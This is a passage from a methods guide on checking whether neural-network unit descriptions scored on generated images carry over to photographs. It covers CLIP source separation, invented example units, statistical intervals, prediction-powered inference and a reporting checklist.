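In CLIP, the main directions of variation can even separate images by source. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, mixed human-made and generated paintings and found that the two kinds largely separated along these directions without any training. Most of the separation survived conversion to greyscale and shrinking to 112 by 112 pixels, so fine texture can't be the whole cause. A classifier on random crops reached 94% accuracy when the crop's side was 40% of the image's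 shorter side, but only 52% when it was 10%.

Asperti also argues that compression plays no part, because resaving the images as PNG files left their features unchanged. This doesn't rule out compression, since PNG is lossless and preserves any compression marks already in the image. In another experiment, changes of less than 5% of the brightness range, almost invisible to people, moved images a long way along the same leading directions. This result is more worrying for unit tests, because it means an experimenter can't judge by eye whether a generated image is within the network's natural range.

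*Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) found that photographs cluster in CLIP's features and most generated images lie outside the cluster. The separation also varies by generator. *Images as Tables* (2026) found that in DINOv3's features, images from BigGAN and GLIDE are easy to separate from photographs, while those from ADM and Midjourney overlap with them more.

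### Units that respond to the source

All of this concerns whole layers, but some individual units respond to the look of generated images. Tang, Lagzian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders*, collected 5,309 learned features with descriptions written by a multimodal model. They sorted the features into groups, most of which cover ordinary content such as animals and objects. Other groups cover style, artifacts, distorted surfaces and impossible structures. One description mentions a stylized look that is "likely generated or edited using artificial techniques". Human annotators agreed with 93% of the matches between descriptions and images across all the groups.

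These features may respond to a visible style, such as flat illustration, rather than to hidden traces. Either kind could make a false description score well against photographs in a description test.

If a layer's features have shifted, the experimenter can test whether the shift drives a later unit. They estimate the shift, Δ, from photographs and generated images that match in content but lack the concept. They then subtract Δ from the layer's features for each generated concept image and run the rest of the network. If the unit's activation drops from 0.90 to 0.50, the shift accounted for 0.40 of the original activation. The subtraction can produce combinations of features that no photograph would, so the altered features need the same Mahalanobis check as the original ones.

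## Deciding whether a result carries over to natural images

A score on generated images is useful if it predicts how strongly the unit will respond to untested photographs, both with and without the described concept. All these controls are meant to support that prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly say that a description should approximate, in words people understand, the function that turns an image into an activation.

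### The carry-over criterion

A result carries over if it meets two conditions on photographs that played no part in writing the description:

- Photographs with the concept activate the unit more than photographs without it, by at least a minimum that the experimenter chose in advance.
- The concept effect in generated images agrees with the concept effect in photographs to within a margin, also chosen in advance, which an equivalence test can check.

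If only the first condition holds, the description works on photographs, but its score on generated images is too high or too low. Both conditions also depend on which photographs the experimenter means. A result that holds for ImageNet's centred objects may fail for street scenes, so the experimenter should name the collection in the claim.

Here are three invented units, each with the description "polka dots". Values are in standard deviations above R−, the average for photographs without dots, so R− is zero.

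| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R+, photographs with dots | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| G−, generated images without dots | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| G+, generated images with dots | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Usual MAD (G+ minus R−) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Concept effect in generated images | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Concept effect in photographs | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Interaction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

All three units pass the usual test. If activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the units' AUCs are 0.94, 0.87 and 0.91. With a minimum effect of 1.0 and a margin of 0.5, only unit A's result carries over to natural images.

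Unit B responds to generated images whatever they show, and generated negatives are enough to detect this. Unit C has almost no source effect, and dots raise its activation by 1.8 in generated images, so it passes with generated negatives too. Only tests on photographs of polka dots show that its result doesn't carry over to natural images.

Unit C's description can still be useful. The unit may respond only to large, regular dots that fill the frame, which are common in generated images but rare in photographs. The experimenter can test this by measuring the unit's activation on the few photographs that show such dots. If they activate it strongly, "close-up of a regular dot pattern" is a better description.

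### Scoring a sample of units both ways

To find out how often results carry over, the experimenter can randomly sample units whose descriptions can be tested on labelled photographs, score each unit on generated images and on photographs, and plot one score against the other.

Several studies have partly tested whether results carry over to natural images. Bouanani and colleagues calculate a score on held-out photographs in addition to their scores on generated images. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates how strongly each photograph shows the labelled concept, and the photograph score is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's activations. This needs no human labels, though SigLIP's mistakes affect the result. Kopf and colleagues compared generated images with photographs using only correct descriptions, so their results can't show how often a false description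 scores well on generated images and badly on photographs.

A high correlation between the two scores supports the method, but it doesn't justify trusting the result for any one unit. Suppose 95 of 100 units have identical scores on both kinds of image, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while the other five behave like unit B and score 1.6 on generated images and 0.1 on photographs. The correlation is still about 0.95, and with ten such units it is 0.90.

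The spread around the trend is more informative than the correlation between scores on generated images and photographs. If the correlation is 0.9 and scores on photographs have a standard deviation of 1, the typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44. A unit with a predicted score of 1.5 could plausibly score from 0.65 to 2.35 on photographs. Generated images could also double every score relative to photographs without lowering the correlation.

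The experimenter should report, for each layer, how many units passed on generated images but failed on photographs. Small samples leave the failure rate uncertain. If none of 30 passing units fails on photographs, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

### Measuring precision and recall on different images

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of image in one score. They define precision as the share of images with the concept that strongly activate the unit, and recall as the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. Some papers swap the two names. If a unit responds to cats and dogs, the description "dog" has perfect precision but misses the cats, while "animal" has perfect recall but covers many images that don't activate the unit.

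Generated images can be used to measure precision, because they are all supposed to show the concept. Measuring recall requires an existing collection of photographs, but people only have to label those that strongly activate the unit. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

The three units show how much the photographs add. The figures below assume that activations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and that 1% of photographs contain dots. An activation counts as strong if only 1% of photographs without dots produce a higher one.

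| | Precision on generated images | Recall on photographs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 45% | 27% | 0.34 |
| Unit B | 23% | 1.3% | 0.02 |
| Unit C | 34% | 2.1% | 0.04 |

Recall easily separates A from C, while precision alone barely does. The experimenter can measure recall from photographs the unit already responds to, without finding new photographs of polka dots. A rare concept can have low recall even when its description is good, so the experimenter should compare recall with how common the concept is in the collection.

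If the whole collection has labels, correlating the labels with activations is better still. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well different scores rank correct descriptions above wrong ones for units with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the type of AUC that CoSy uses and 0.70 for the mean activation difference. Most of the units tested were output units, and they warn that hidden units may differ.

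### What MAIA gained from using both sources

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested versions of MAIA with fewer tools. One could only look up the ImageNet photographs that most activated a unit, and another could only experiment on generated images. Neither matched the full system. The researchers also replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DALL-E 3. The table gives the difference in average activation between positive and neutral images, using the image sources named in the published results.

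| Network | ImageNet photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP image encoder | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

The results show that the two sources work better together for finding descriptions that predict responses to generated images, and the evidence looks particularly strong in CLIP. Because the test images were generated, a description that fits how a unit responds to generated images has an advantage in the test, even if it fits photographs less well. Finding out whether the two sources also work better together for photographs would require repeating the test with photographs as the positive and neutral images.

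In some runs, MAIA stopped experimenting too early, after it generated an image that activated a unit more than any of the photographs it had looked up. In one case the image was an underwater scene, and MAIA gave the unit an overly specific description based on that single picture.

### Predicting responses to photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images that strongly or weakly activated a channel of Inception V1, then asked them to predict which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or feature visualizations optimized for the channel.

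In the main experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing feature visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered almost four seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 participants replicated the result, and experts did no better than beginners. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for visualizations.

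So the synthetic images did carry over, but with more than twice as many errors as the photographs. Applying the 10-point gap to diffusion images would be a mistake, because they look far more like photographs than feature visualizations do. The reference photographs also had an advantage, since they came from the same dataset as the test photographs. Each test pair contrasted one of the channel's strongest activations with one of its weakest, so the task was about as easy as it could be.

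The design would work well for descriptions. People could read a description such as "polka dots", see two photographs and choose the one they expect to activate the unit more. Including pairs from the middle of the unit's activation range would make the test harder and more realistic.

### Swapping the source and keeping everything else

Another way to check a synthetic experiment is to repeat it with photographs and change nothing else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a good example from a different kind of research in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They tested whether language models also trained on images use visual representations when reasoning about text. For each model, they found the direction in its internal activations that separates text from images, removed it, and measured whether performance fell more on spatial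 puzzles than on logic puzzles.

For several models, the "images" were random pixels or random image tokens, so the direction might have reflected only how the models handle nonsense. The researchers therefore rebuilt it from 50 photographs in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, with the same prompts, calculations and puzzles. The main effect survived in all four models where they repeated the intervention, but some details changed:

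- In Qwen3-VL-8B, the old and new directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Yet the extra damage to the spatial task rose from 30 percentage points to 79.
- In Liquid, the new direction had to be removed at half strength to reproduce the original result. At higher strengths it damaged both kinds of task.
- In Emu3, the effect in the early layers survived. A second effect in the final layers disappeared, with an estimate of zero and a 95% interval from −9 to 9 points.

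In Qwen, two almost identical representations produced effects of very different sizes, so a small layer distance does not guarantee similar effects. The researchers also ran the swap in reverse for Janus-Pro, whose original direction came from photographs. Removing the direction lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 25 points with photographs and 21 with random pixels.

A source swap for a unit description follows the same plan. The experimenter replaces the generated polka dots with photographed ones, keeps the description, preprocessing, number of images and scoring rule the same, and reports separately whether the effect has the same direction and whether it has a similar size. Zhang and colleagues' success rate is weak evidence of how often the result of a description test would carry over, because random pixels differ from photographs much more than diffusion images do.

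### When there are few photographs of the concept

Most free-text descriptions have no labelled photographs, but a handful may be enough. If activations on photographs with dots have a standard deviation of 1, ten independent photographs give a 95% interval of about ±0.7 around their mean. The interval would typically be 1.3 to 2.7 for unit A and −0.4 to 1.0 for unit C, so ten photographs could distinguish the two units.

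Researchers usually find photographs by searching a large collection with a text-and-image model and having people check the results. As with content checks, the search should not use the network under test. The top results tend to be the clearest, most typical examples, much like generated images. A random sample of all the confirmed matches, including lower-ranked ones, is more representative.

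If the search finds nothing, the experimenter can validate the method on other concepts. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, turn this idea into a confidence interval. For each of T concepts that do have photographs, the experimenter subtracts the effect in generated images from the effect in photographs. This gives T gaps, sorted from Δ₍₁₎ to Δ₍T₎. If the new concept has an effect of e in generated images, the interval for its effect in photographs is

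$$\left[e+\Delta_{(k_L)},\; e+\Delta_{(k_U)}\right],\qquad k_L=\left\lfloor (T+1)\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right\rfloor,\quad k_U=\left\lceil (T+1)\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)\right\rceil$$

where α is the accepted error rate. With 19 concepts and a 90% interval, the endpoints use the smallest and largest gaps. If the gaps run from −0.6 to 0.2 and the new effect is 1.8, the interval is 1.2 to 2.0. If just one of the 19 concepts had behaved like unit C, with a gap of −1.5, the lower end would be 0.3. With fewer than 19 concepts, there is no finite 90% interval at all, and a 95% interval needs 39.

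(Strictly, this interval covers the result that the experimenter would have got from a sample of photographs like those for the other concepts. An interval for the true average is wider.)

Tan and Zrnic demonstrated the approach on opinion surveys, using a language model to simulate the respondents. Intervals computed as if the simulated answers were real were too narrow and missed the true averages. Intervals adjusted with 33 questions from an earlier survey contained the true averages at the intended rate.

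The guarantee requires the new concept to be exchangeable with the others, meaning it could just as well have been any of them. This is doubtful for descriptions, because whatever makes a concept hard to find in photographs may also make it hard to generate. Tan and Zrnic have a version that gives more weight to concepts similar to the new one, and they show that its coverage falls as the concepts become less exchangeable.

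Finding 19 concepts that activate the same unit will also be difficult. The experimenter can instead pool many units from one layer, each with its own description. The 90% then applies to the pool as a whole, and the failures may all be in one kind of unit, such as units that respond to texture.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

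$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i)-Y_i\right)$$

The first term is the average prediction over N cases without a trusted measurement. The second is the average prediction error over n cases that have one, and subtracting it removes the bias. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where σ² with each subscript is the variance of the prediction errors or of the predictions. The predictions may be badly wrong without making the estimate biased.

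No published study appears to have applied this method to unit descriptions. It doesn't directly fit generated images because, as *PERRY* (2025) points out, it assumes a large set of real observations that lack only their labels, and a wholly generated sample has no real observations.

The experimenter can treat captions as the observations. They write 1,020 captions of polka-dot scenes and generate an image for each. They then pick 20 of the captions at random and find a photograph matching each one. The unit's activation on the photograph is the trusted measurement Y, and its activation on the generated image is the prediction f(X).

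For unit C, the 1,000 generated images without photographs average 1.9. If the 20 generated images paired with photographs activate the unit by 1.6 more than their photographs do, subtracting this difference gives an estimate of 0.3, which is correct even though the generated images alone would give 1.9. With standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 within pairs, the 95% interval is about −0.1 to 0.7.

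The 20 photographs alone would give almost the same interval, because adding the generated images improves precision only as much as four more photographs would. If the correlation were below 0.5, adding them would reduce precision. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the method doesn't automatically outperform an analysis of the trusted data alone.

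A common improvement, used in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), multiplies every prediction by a weight λ. At λ = 0.6, the generated images in this example are worth about 11 extra photographs. Finding those photographs may take less work than generating and checking 1,000 images.

Song and colleagues list three assumptions, which translate to this design as follows:

- **The cases with trusted measurements come from the same population as the rest.** If the experimenter skips captions that have no matching photograph, the correction applies only to scenes that are easy to find.
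- **The prediction rule is independent of the data.** Adjusting the prompts until the generated images match the 20 photographs would make the errors look too small.
- **Every case has the information needed for a prediction.** A caption that the generator can't draw has no usable prediction, and dropping it changes the population.

The formula for the interval also relies on a large-sample approximation, and 20 photographs is close to the minimum for using it. The result applies to the scenes in the list of captions, which may differ from the scenes with polka dots that photographers encounter.

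The method works better when there are many photographs but few labels, as when measuring recall. Suppose 2,000 photographs strongly activate a unit. People label a random 200 and find dots in 35%. A vision-language model finds dots in 42% of the same 200 and in 40% of the other 1,800. The corrected estimate is 40 − (42 − 35) = 33%. If the model and the people disagree on 22 of the 200, the margin of error is 5 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the human labels alone.

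Statisticians have also developed methods for samples that are entirely generated. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gets better estimates when errors on synthetic data help predict errors on real data. The method in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) falls back on the real data when the synthetic data are poor. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) is closest to this setting because it adds diffusion images to a small set of photographs, but it aims to measure a classifier's uncertainty. For most description tests, a plain average over 20 photographs is simpler and nearly as good.

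### A decision procedure

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive. Their order is a matter of judgement, since no study has compared different orders.

1. **Look at the generated images.** If most don't show the concept, the test can't assess the description.
2. **Use any labelled photographs of the concept.** They need no generator, so if they exist this is the cheapest strong test. If their average is clearly below the chosen minimum, the description fails for photographs, whatever the generated images show.
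3. **Add unrelated generated negatives.** One set serves every unit in the network. If the concept effect nearly disappears, as for unit B, reject the result.
4. **Label the photographs that activate the unit most.** Fifty are enough for a first look. If the concept is no more common among them than in the whole collection, the description is probably wrong or covers only a small part of what the unit responds to.
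5. **Add near misses and percentile checks.** Near misses can show that the description is too broad. Percentiles and layer distances only show where to look more closely.
6. **Search for 10 to 20 photographs if step 2 wasn't possible.** This is the step that catches unit C.
7. **Use matched pairs, regeneration and local edits to explain a failure.** They take the most work and are seldom needed for a result that has passed everything else.

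Few researchers can do all this for thousands of units. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) note that more tools and more rounds of testing make automated naming more reliable but require too many resources for a whole dictionary of learned features. They name only the few dozen features that a task needs and recommend that a person check the names. Similarly, researchers can use the first three steps to screen a whole layer and reserve the rest for units that matter to a conclusion.

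Sometimes the controls disagree:

| Finding | Likely reason | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Concept effect in generated images only | The unit needs large, clean or typical examples | The result doesn't carry over; try a narrower description |
| Concept effect in photographs only | Something that accompanies the concept drives the unit, or the generator draws the concept badly | The description predicts activations but may name the wrong cause; edit some photographs |
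| Two generators disagree | The unit responds to one generator's style | Decide from photographs |
| Large layer distance, but no shift in the unit within matched pairs | The images differ in ways that don't affect the unit | Trust the pairs for this unit |
| Generated images activate the unit more than any photograph of the concept | Exaggerated examples or artifacts | Repeat the score without those images and report both |

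The second row shows the case in which photographs can mislead. For example, the label "cat" for the carton unit can pass on photographs but fail on generated images of cats without cartons. The label might be good enough for predicting activations on similar photographs, but it is wrong as a claim about what the unit responds to, for which the generated images are better evidence.

If the experimenter finds no photographs of the concept, a result that passes every other control is only a working hypothesis about photographs, because unit C would also have passed those controls.

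### Reporting checklist

- The unit, its layer, the exact description and the photographs used to write it
- The generator and its version, all prompts and settings, and the number of seeds
- How many images failed the content check, for each kind of image
- File format, compression, resizing and cropping for each source
- All four cell means with their standard deviations and numbers of images, or a clear statement of which cell is missing
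- The concept effect, source effect and interaction, each with a confidence interval
- Results for each kind of generated negative and for each generator
- The minimum effect and margin, and whether the experimenter set them before seeing the results
- How many units were tested, how the experimenter chose them, and how many passed on generated images but failed on photographs
- The collection of photographs to which the conclusion applies
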